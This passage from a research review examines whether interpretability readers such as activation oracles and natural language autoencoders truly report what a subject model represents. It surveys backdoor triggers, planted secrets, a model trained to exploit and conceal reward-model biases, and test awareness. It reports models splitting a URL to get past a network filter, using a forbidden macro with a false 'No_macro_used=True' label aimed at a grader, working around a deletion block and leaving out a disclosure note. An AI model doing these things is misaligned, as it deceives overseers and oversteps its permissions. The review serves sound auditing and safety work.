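Qwen3-8B's behaviour still drifted a little. Its training data described only the old behaviour, but when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the second term, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

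Even labels from a different model worked to some extent. When Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, the trained Qwen still explained itself better than it explained either original model, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. It could explain them 90.5% of the time, while a model that hadn't been taught the answers did no better than chance.

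Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps at the same places changed the answer and the explanation by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the model reuses the computation behind its answer when it explains the answer. The result fits the idea that a copy predicts itself by working out what it would say, and imitation of the training labels alone would not explain it. It doesn't establish that the model can inspect its computations more generally, and the researchers don't claim that.

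### Why the studies may disagree

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's, since both used nearly the same pair of models. They think self-advantages may be fragile, as the earlier failure with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B suggests. They also think the amount of training data may matter, because a model may have to learn how the subject model generally behaves before it can benefit from any special access. This is easy to learn when every question is about a hint, but it may take far more than 24,000 examples when the behaviours range from coding errors to strange turns in a story.

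The kind of answer may also matter. In Li's hint task, the subject model answers with a single letter, so a copy can work out the alternative answer in one pass through its layers. Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` appears somewhere in a long reply, and the label depends on how often it appears across many replies. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately can't generate 30 replies first. It has to rely on general patterns in how models like it behave, which another model can learn from the same examples.

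Guo's results suggest the same thing. The match with current behaviour was weakest for refusals, the only task where the researchers had to judge behaviour from a full written response. But answer length can't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a hint task. Their models were different and at least one was much larger, so the comparison involves several changes at once.

I think the evidence supports a fairly narrow kind of privileged access. A model has an advantage when it can quickly compute what it would do, or when the vectors are in its own format. I don't yet see good evidence for the broader idea that it can describe its own computations in general better than another model trained equally well.

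### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

A model can also learn to report on changes to its weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, wanted to find out what fine-tuning had done to a model when the training data is secret or too large to read. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by producing many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a change that the researchers chose and can therefore describe. They then train a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these versions answer a question about itself:

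$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

$M_i$ is a fine-tuned version, $A$ is the shared adapter, $\oplus$ means adding the adapter on top, and $y_i$ is the correct answer to the question $q$. The original weights and the fine-tuning stay fixed.

In their first test, each version had a hidden topic and a secret trigger. One version talked about the NBA, but only if the user's message began with the words "Your SEP code is" and a number starting with 432. The researchers made 4,760 such versions, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them, and asked the other 100 "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, answers with the adapter averaged 4.76. Answers without it scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew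 the trigger and could use it in all 20 conversations. It also scored 4.66 on a type of trigger it had never trained on, an invisible character in the message.

In the second test, each version was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to produce that headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But each adapter was nearly useless on the other's test. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training data and hope that more variety would help.

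They also trained an adapter to name the trigger instead of the topic, but it got none of the 100 cases right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that naming the trigger is harder because the model has to run a detector backwards, whereas to name a hidden topic it only has to activate some form of the behaviour it has learned. They compare naming the trigger to finding a password from its hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a serious gap for someone checking a model for backdoors, because the trigger determines when the model is dangerous.

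### Passing activations in or asking the model

Goel and colleagues ask the changed model a question without passing in any activations. The model can use all its weights and layers to answer, whereas an activation reader gets only the vectors that someone has selected. Their method also doesn't require choosing layers, positions or scale. A hidden behaviour that a text doesn't trigger might leave little trace in the activations for that text. But Goel and colleagues don't know whether their adapter mainly responds to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

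The disadvantage is that the adapter becomes part of the model it reports on. Goel and colleagues warn that it could interfere with the change it is meant to describe, and that the adapted model has no access to the original for comparison. An activation reader doesn't change the subject model, and a researcher can apply it to a particular token, such as the one just before a suspicious decision. Because the reader is a separate model, training the subject model to deny a secret wouldn't necessarily make the reader deny it.

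Interference may be manageable where the aim is to explain ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for behavioural drift to 1% of their training examples, and the trained model's responses to ordinary prompts barely changed. Developers could therefore add this kind of training last, once they are satisfied with everything else. The penalty didn't make the predictions more accurate. Li and colleagues advise checking self-descriptions against stricter methods when the stakes are high, and note that a model that understands itself better may also be better at deception.

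In the same study, Karvonen and colleagues tested both approaches on ordinary behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a prompt edit would change what Gemma-3-27B did. Its score was how often it rated a true claim as more likely than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.814 with the transcript alone. Access to an activation oracle gave 0.810, a natural language autoencoder 0.808 and an SAE 0.812, so none of them helped. Models trained to predict their own behaviour, which simply answered when asked, scored within 0.03 of Opus reading their transcripts.

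Opus is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, so matching it is respectable for a small model. A model as strong as Opus might do better at explaining itself, but the study didn't test that. The activation tools seem to have failed because their output usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included this causal link for three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

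## What readers have found in audits: planted secrets, hidden objectives and unspoken awareness of being tested

In that last comparison, an investigator with a reader did no better than one with only the transcript. Readers should be more useful when a model represents something that the transcript leaves out, such as a secret. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a secret or a hidden motive and count how often investigators find it.

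### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on three groups of models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. The first group consists of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, that play the word game Taboo. Each gives hints towards a word such as "moon" but never says it. Models in the second group treat the user as a man or as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. In the third group, Llama 3.3 70B receives a prompt that includes an instruction in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction without disclosing it.

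In the Taboo test, the researchers tell the subject model, "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and it gives a harmless reply. They pass activations from this exchange to the oracle and ask, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle is a copy of the ordinary Gemma and was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it could not have learned the secret word in training.

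The oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that uses a model's internals, based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. On the hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The earlier methods also took more work, because Cywiński and colleagues tuned a pipeline of up to four steps for each task.

However, an investigator may not need access to a model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues also had the models write the user's message, starting from words like "The secret is". This probably works because the models learned to keep the secret in their own replies but not in text they write as the user. The oracles did at least as well as this method on two of the three tasks and worse on the other. The result on hidden instructions is also harder to interpret than the one on Taboo, because the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form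 and an oracle that recovered the string might decode it by itself.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could help identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model. They trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and took the difference between their activations at the first ten tokens. The oracle described these differences. An agent built on GPT-5 received ten of the descriptions, could also talk to both models, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5.

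Agents with the oracle and agents with the Activation Difference Lens both averaged about 2, slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models. A 2 means that the agent identified the rough topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. To score 4, it also had to say that something was off and unsafe. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these models allow scores above 2, since only one of the six misbehaved much outside its own topic. But the models still gave bad advice within their topics, so an agent that had identified finance could have discovered this by asking about investments. The oracle's advantage here is mainly convenience, because it worked with one fixed question, while the Activation Difference Lens needed about 100 trial runs to set its steering strength.

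### One motive behind dozens of habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder problem, in which the investigator has to find a single motive behind many odd habits. The subject model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 based on earlier work by Marks and colleagues. It first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to give answers that score well.) One bias favours recipes with chocolate, and another penalises advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

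The investigator is Claude Sonnet 4.6, running as an agent. The team chose it because it doesn't know about the earlier work on this game. It can talk to the subject model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. At the end it submits a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 grades. To win, the agent must do more than list the subject model's habits; it must establish that the model knows they exploit documented flaws in reward models.

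According to Anthropic, agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent gets the model to put chocolate in a recipe, reads the NLA's descriptions across the reply and finds a phrase like "known reward model biases". These phrases appear most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward model biases. It didn't reliably help agents in any condition.

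The most interesting result is the success without training data. When Bricken and colleagues built an agent for this game, it could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. The SAE may have been little more than a way to search for those documents. Here, both tools were trained only on general text. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned about the fictional study.

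An NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. It made no difference for agents that could search only the pre-training text, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than agents with the full collection, which mostly searched the later training data and missed the documents. A plain search can match an NLA if the incriminating text exists and the investigator looks in the right place.

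Some of the team's choices helped the NLA. They changed Bricken and colleagues' grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This seems fair, since an agent without training data has little other evidence to offer, but the win rates depend partly on the change. The choice of layer mattered more. The team trained this NLA just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way up, the depth used for the team's other evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An investigator who didn't know about the earlier finding might well have picked the usual layer and failed.

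At these win rates, roughly six of every seven reports miss the motive. Running the agent many times would probably produce a correct report, but the investigator would still have to recognise it. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect a habit to the idea behind it, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

### How far planted cases carry over

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer, so they can count a reader's misses as well as its hits. The Taboo result shows that a reader can recover a word the model has learned not to say, which is hard to show when nobody knows the model's secrets.

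But planted secrets are probably easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in activations, which is why 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models was ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues still caution that their models differ from the originals in only a few respects, while realistic post-training changes much more. Planted secrets are also easy to put into words. The Haiku model, for example, was trained on documents that describe its motive in plain English. If a model instead picks up a tendency gradually from many small rewards, its training data may contain no such description, and a reader would have to compose one.

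Games in which every model has a secret also can't show how often a reader raises a false alarm. Oracles tend to answer even when their confidence is low, so one that is asked about "the secret word" may name one even if the model has none. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and if hidden motives are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most reports wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a hidden motive, and that a reader reports a hidden motive in 15% of those models and in 3% of the others. Among 10,000 models, 15 of its reports would be right and 297 would be wrong.

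### Odd behaviour in real Claude models

Investigators of real models can't check a reader's output against a known answer, so they need other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several such investigations, most of them from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude models.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the team changed the drink to champagne. In the five such conversations the team looked at, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model started writing in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

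These references often came before any plausible cue, so the team suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The team later found training examples of this kind. This is probably the most convincing of the case studies, because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. Retraining without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

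In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The team checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result.

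The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs support the early calculation but don't show what the references to deception mean. Someone who read only the description at that token might have accused the model of lying about the answer, although the number it gave was correct.

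The evidence is thinner for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In a training task that prohibited macros, it used one and put the line `No_macro_used=True` in its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Anyone who read the script could have seen both the macro and the false label, so the NLA added only a possible motive. The team's main support for taking such motives seriously is the experiment in which changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description made Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers.

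### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the test misleading. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also represent the situation as a test without mentioning it. One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail Kyle, an engineer who is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

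To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers flagged a transcript if at least one did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what the model believes about its situation, so the team changed the situation in three ways that should make a test seem more or less likely. They then checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected.

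Anthropic's researchers first compared evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had probably picked up the topic. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. Ten of the 16 evaluations had more than 5% of transcripts flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% from the SWE-bench Verified programming problems, and less than 1% of conversations on claude.ai. With only two of 50 transcripts flagged, the true noise floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 26% is clearly above it, but a rate of 6% might not be.

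The team then steered the model towards or away from the idea of being in a test. They computed the steering vectors from the difference between activations on a prompt that mentions testing and on a similar one that doesn't. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the idea led to more flagged transcripts and steering away from it led to fewer. This evidence is limited because the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may simply have described what they had added.

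Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, one multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both involve changes to the text. A reader that guessed from traces of the text would respond to those changes even if the subject model had not concluded that it was being tested. The team argues that such guessing is less likely with an NLA than with a method that is given the whole conversation, because the verbalizer gets only one activation at a time and so has less to infer from.

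Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that the score depends on how many tokens they sample. If each description has a probability $p$ of referring to a test, and the descriptions are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ descriptions does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 50 tokens, a score of 26% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.6%. With 300 tokens, the same $p$ would give a score of 84%, and the noise floor would rise from 4% to 22%. Descriptions from the same transcript tend to resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, the score is useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions measured in the same way.

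The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in a larger share of transcripts than the NLA method flagged. This is partly because the 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long and seldom fell in the sentence that stated this suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the model treats a scenario as real.

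The team prefers the NLA to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because the question may prompt the model to connect clues that it hadn't connected while responding, and because a deceptive model could lie.

### Readers in system cards since June 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), a report on its tests of these models, compares three ways of measuring this awareness. The NLA score is now the percentage of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions refer to a test, so it doesn't automatically rise with the number of tokens. Anthropic also used linear probes, and asked the model to rate how likely the conversation was to be an artificial test. All three scores were higher for test scenarios that seemed more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with each other across transcripts. They differed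 most on tests built from real Claude Code sessions. The NLA and the model's own ratings often distinguished these from real work, but the probes hardly could. Anthropic says the three methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

By this point NLAs were part of Anthropic's routine monitoring. During most of Mythos 5's post-training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA on the transcripts that looked most concerning, searching for mismatches between the model's written reasoning and the NLA's descriptions. In one transcript, the instructions prohibited internet access and a filter had blocked a web address. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the address into pieces such as "ht" and "tps://". The NLA's descriptions of those pieces referred to a trick for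 getting past the filter. In another transcript, the model gave up on an exhaustive search after one tool call. The descriptions referred to a token budget about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens remained.

Anthropic cautions that NLA descriptions are not reliable readouts of what a model is thinking, and one of its examples shows why. In a simulated conversation about retraining, the model calmly refused to consent and said it would not sabotage anything. The NLA's descriptions of this passage referred to weighing sabotage. The descriptions may reflect only the topic, since the conversation was about the model's autonomy and the model had itself brought up sabotage to rule it out.

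The study of grader awareness in the same system card is more thorough. Anthropic used a version of the model other than the final one and focused on coding tasks from its training. References to a grader were most common in tasks where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model would exploit a grader that is itself a language model, and they became more common as training went on. Most only acknowledged that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was tailoring its work to the grader. Probes also gave higher readings on the transcripts that the NLA had picked out. Anthropic also tried SAEs but couldn't measure grader awareness with them.

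Anthropic then suppressed directions associated with grader awareness in the model's activations. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or declared that it had followed the user's instructions, and its reward fell. So these directions affect behaviour, though mostly its style. This supports the NLA's descriptions only indirectly, because the directions came from pairs of prompts and not from the NLA. Rewriting the training tasks to look more like real use also made these habits less common, but it reduced the NLA's measure of grader awareness only modestly, so grader awareness is evidently not the only cause of the habits.

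Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a similar search, mostly on an early version of that model. In one transcript, the model noticed that two expense rules covered the same receipt, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the NLA's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", though the task didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround. Just before that, the descriptions suggested that the user had approved the deletion, but the user hadn't. The search covered transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so it can't show how common such cases are in ordinary use.

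Even when a reader correctly detects that a model represents its situation as a test, that representation may not have affected what the model did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Opus 5, says in Anthropic's system card that every model it examined could distinguish its evaluations from real use when asked. The institute is unsure whether models act on this awareness without mentioning it, though there is some evidence that they can. Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with test awareness in Mythos 5. Suppressing one of them clearly reduced the model's references to being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour, but some unrelated control directions affected misaligned behaviour by a similar amount.

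## Whether a reader reports the subject model, the input text or its own knowledge

A reader's correct answer may come from the subject model, the input text or the reader's own knowledge. The main attempt to separate these possibilities is *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by a team led by Millicent Li at Northeastern University. A different Li led the work on training models to explain their own computations. The Northeastern-led team tested Patchscopes and readers trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data, using Llama 3.1 and Ministral, two open models with eight billion parameters each.

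### A model that gets only the text

The first experiment uses a standard benchmark of factual questions, of the kind Ghandeharioun and colleagues used for Patchscopes. The subject model processes a short text such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the reader has to name the country's currency. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or the constellation a star belongs to. The trained reader gets the activations at every token. For comparison, an untrained copy of the same model gets the text and the question but no activations. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

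On Llama, the reader and the text-only model both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact. On Ministral, the text-only model scored higher (0.68 against 0.61), mostly because it was much better at constellations (0.67 against 0.39).

Li and colleagues argue that a reader with access to privileged information should have scored higher than the text-only model. That seems too strong for this benchmark. The text-only model is a copy of the subject model, so it has the same knowledge about New Zealand. A reader that found "dollar" in the activations would score the same as one that found only "New Zealand" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. The tie therefore can't distinguish these two cases, which supports the team's more important conclusion that a good score on this benchmark is no evidence of privileged information.

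The reader's answer in the New Zealand example suggests that it relied on the input text. It gave the country's official currency as "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which is wrong and repeats the input. When the researchers asked for the "monetary unit" instead, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar.

The question can also influence the answer, as researchers found by adding a wrong answer to it. The reader corrected the currency to the dollar when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but agreed that it was "indeed the Shekel" when the question firmly stated that it was the shekel. Across the benchmark, such wrong suggestions considerably lowered the trained reader's accuracy.

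### Answering from reconstructed text

A reader can rely on the input text only if the activations preserve it. To measure how well they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct web passages from their layer-15 activations, using a collection of 8.8 million passages. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

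With the activations from every token, the score was 95. One test sentence ended "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", and the model reproduced it word for word. With only the last token's activation, the score fell to 6, or to 13 with T5, an older and smaller model better suited to this job. T5's version of the sentence kept the structure and the date but replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium.

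An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the benchmark questions from the text reconstructed from all the activations. It averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reader. It did at least as well on four of the six kinds of fact, but worse on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84) and playing positions (0.58 against 0.66). When both methods used layer 15 alone, the trained reader still scored higher on these two athlete tasks, according to the team's own figures, although the team claims that reconstruction always does better in that setting.

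This shows only that a reader could do well by recovering the input text. The reconstruction model was trained solely to recover text, on a huge collection of passages, while the LatentQA reader was trained on about 17,000 examples of a different task. The concern applies more directly to activation oracles, because their training includes predicting the preceding text.

Giving the reader a single activation makes text inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. Using T5's poor reconstructions of the text from one activation, Llama still named the right currency 44% of the time.

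### PersonaQA

A better test needs facts that the subject model has learned and the reader hasn't. Li and colleagues built one by inventing 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They used language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and trained the subject model, but not the reader, on these texts. The subject model then processed the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x" from the activations.

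The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, Aziz's attributes fit the stereotype his name suggests. The shuffled version keeps the name but gives him attributes that don't fit it. In the fantasy version, everything is invented, including the name. The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Trained reader | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
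| Original | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, biryani, cricket, Scrabble | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, asado, skiing, Ticket to Ride | 3.5% | 1% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, Zephyrball, Lexical Read | 0% | 0% |

For country of origin alone, the reader's accuracy fell from 72% on the original version to 3% on the shuffled one. With Ministral, it fell from 100% to 1%.

The most telling result came when the researchers scored the reader's answers about the model trained on shuffled facts against the original facts instead. On country of origin, 94% of the answers matched. The subject model had trained on hundreds of texts that described Aziz as French, but the reader still connected the name with Pakistan. The reader had evidently recovered the name, or at least something about its origin, and used its own associations for the rest.

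### A reader that knows more than the subject model

If readers fill gaps from their own knowledge, a reader taught new facts should report them even when the subject model doesn't know them. To test this, Li and colleagues created a larger fantasy world of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained a copy of Llama on biographies and interviews of 160 of these people, then trained that copy on LatentQA to make it a reader.

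The researchers first paired this reader with a subject model that had learned about all 200 people, and tested it on the 40 people missing from the reader's own training. It averaged 24%, compared with zero in the earlier fantasy test. The researchers conclude that a reader may need much the same knowledge as the model it reads. But this reader had learned nothing about these 40 people. It had learned the list of possible answers, and picking at random from ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. The score could therefore come from a mixture of guessing and some real reading.

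The same reader was then used on ordinary Llama, which had never been trained on any of these people and so had no information linking them to Veloria or Zephyrball. The reader still gave the expected answers 27% of the time on average, and 45% of the time for favourite food. This test used names the reader had learned, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the earlier test's. It does show that a reader can recognise a name in the activations and report its own knowledge of that person as the subject model's.

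### Whether the facts were in the activations

The reader may have scored near zero on shuffled and fantasy facts because the activations contained little information about them, rather than because it failed to read them. When prompted directly, the subject model correctly completed between 50% and 92% of statements about the fantasy people, depending on the attribute. But the reader got activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", a sentence that doesn't ask for any of those attributes. A model can store someone's favourite board game without retrieving it every time it processes their name.

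A linear probe offers a partial check, because it can find an attribute in an activation without any stored facts about the people. In the larger fantasy world, Li and colleagues trained probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 25%, about the same as the trained reader's 24%. This suggests that the activations held little information about the attributes, though the probes used only the last token's activation from layer 15, and other positions may hold more.

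In the fantasy version, the reader may also fail because it doesn't know the word. A probe only has to choose from a list of labels, but a reader that has never seen "Zephyrball" would have to produce the word from the direction the subject model uses for it. Its failure to do so doesn't show that it ignored the activation. The shuffled version is fairer because "France" and "skiing" are ordinary words. Weak information in the activation can't fully explain the shuffled result either, because a faithful reader with nothing to report would not have kept answering with the stereotype.

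Patchscopes scored higher on shuffled facts, with 24% on favourite sport and 27% on board games, but repeated guessing explains most of the result. The scoring rule accepts a correct answer from any of 32 layers, and when the researchers gave a text-only model 32 attempts at the same questions, it scored 19% on both. Patchscopes was also surprisingly unstable. Its average on the first benchmark rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same calculations one after another instead of in parallel on several processors.

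All of these results come from models with eight billion parameters, and the team acknowledges that larger ones might behave differently.

### The reply from the makers of activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA because the original data was not public. It has 100 people with shuffled attributes, and 500 biographies and interviews for each person. As in the original test, the subject model trains on these texts and then processes only "My name is" followed by a name, while the oracle is a copy of the model from before this training.

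On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full activation oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, but the versions with less varied training did about as well. Karvonen and colleagues say the difference may come from how Haiku learned the facts or from how they trained its oracle. The oracles also clearly beat Patchscopes at choosing between two possible answers.

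The team takes this as evidence that the oracles extract some information that exists only in the subject model's weights. This is plausible, but the rise from 5% to 14% may include other improvements. Some attributes are more common than others, so a reader that has learned to give short answers naming a popular food or sport will be right more often than one that gives rambling answers. Researchers could check this by passing activations from the original model, which never learned about these people, to the same oracle. If the oracle still scored 14%, the facts weren't coming from the activations.

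Karvonen and colleagues also question how much any reader could have found. They couldn't train a probe for comparison, because often only three to five people shared an attribute. The fine-tuned models' knowledge seemed brittle too. The models answered open-ended questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy, but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions. The activations may therefore not have encoded the facts robustly.

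If so, low scores on PersonaQA are weaker evidence against readers than they first appear. But the brittleness doesn't make the oracles' successes more convincing, and a reader that reports Pakistan when the subject model learned France is still wrong.

### One text, several models

A stronger test keeps the text fixed and changes the subject model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this kind that used Taboo models, which are versions of ordinary base models that have learned a secret word. The researchers trained natural language autoencoders on four base models and applied them, without retraining, to the Taboo versions.

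Each base model had three such versions. All three processed the same user message inside the same chat template, but the autoencoder's descriptions gave a different answer for each. Recovering the shared text can't explain the difference, and neither can the reader's own knowledge, since the same reader, with the same weights, described all three.

The Taboo result is better evidence than a high score on questions about currencies, because only the subject model's weights varied. It doesn't show how the subject models use the information. Fine-tuning had also made the secret central to the model's behaviour, whereas a fact such as someone's favourite board game may not be encoded in an activation until the task requires it. The PersonaQA failures therefore don't necessarily contradict the Taboo result.

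### A reader copied from the model under investigation

The audit of the Haiku model that exploits supposed biases of reward models has a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized their autoencoder from the audited model, so the reader's weights contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study before it read any activations. Its descriptions sometimes named the study even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

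This knowledge could make the copy a better reader. A reader without it might detect that an activation concerns some kind of scoring error but be unable to identify which one, just as a reader with no knowledge of Zephyrball can't name it. A copy of the audited model has both the concept and the same way of encoding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that brings out the model's latent knowledge. They also note that a developer auditing a production model would initialize the reader from that model.

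The same knowledge makes the copy's reports of what happened at a particular token less reliable. Suppose the subject model adds chocolate to a recipe from a learned habit, and the activation represents only chocolate and recipes. The reader's own knowledge includes the fact that a preference for chocolate is on the study's list, so it could add "known reward model biases" to its description from that knowledge alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that the reader may infer more than the activation encodes.

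How much this matters depends on the claim. The auditing agent mainly had to establish that the model had learned that its habits matched documented biases. If the reader's mention of the study came from its own weights, the audit could still be right about this, because the reader began as a copy of the audited model and got that knowledge from it. But the mention would be poor evidence that the model's activations represented reward models while it wrote the recipe, or that this representation caused it to include chocolate.

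Some evidence suggests that the reader did more than repeat knowledge stored in its weights. It mentioned reward models most often at a token where earlier work had often found related features, and autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. If those autoencoders also started from the audited model, their weights held the same knowledge, so that knowledge alone would not explain why the mentions appeared at only one layer.

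Swapping the models would test this more directly. Researchers could have the audited model's reader describe activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that is writing a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned the known reward-model biases, the reader would be adding them. Researchers could also have a reader made from ordinary Haiku describe the audited model's activations. If it mentioned the biases, that would be strong evidence that they came from the activations, because this reader never learned about the study. Both swaps look feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

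### Controls for a sound evaluation

An evaluation needs at least three controls to show that a reader reports the subject model, because each control leaves open an explanation that another can rule out.

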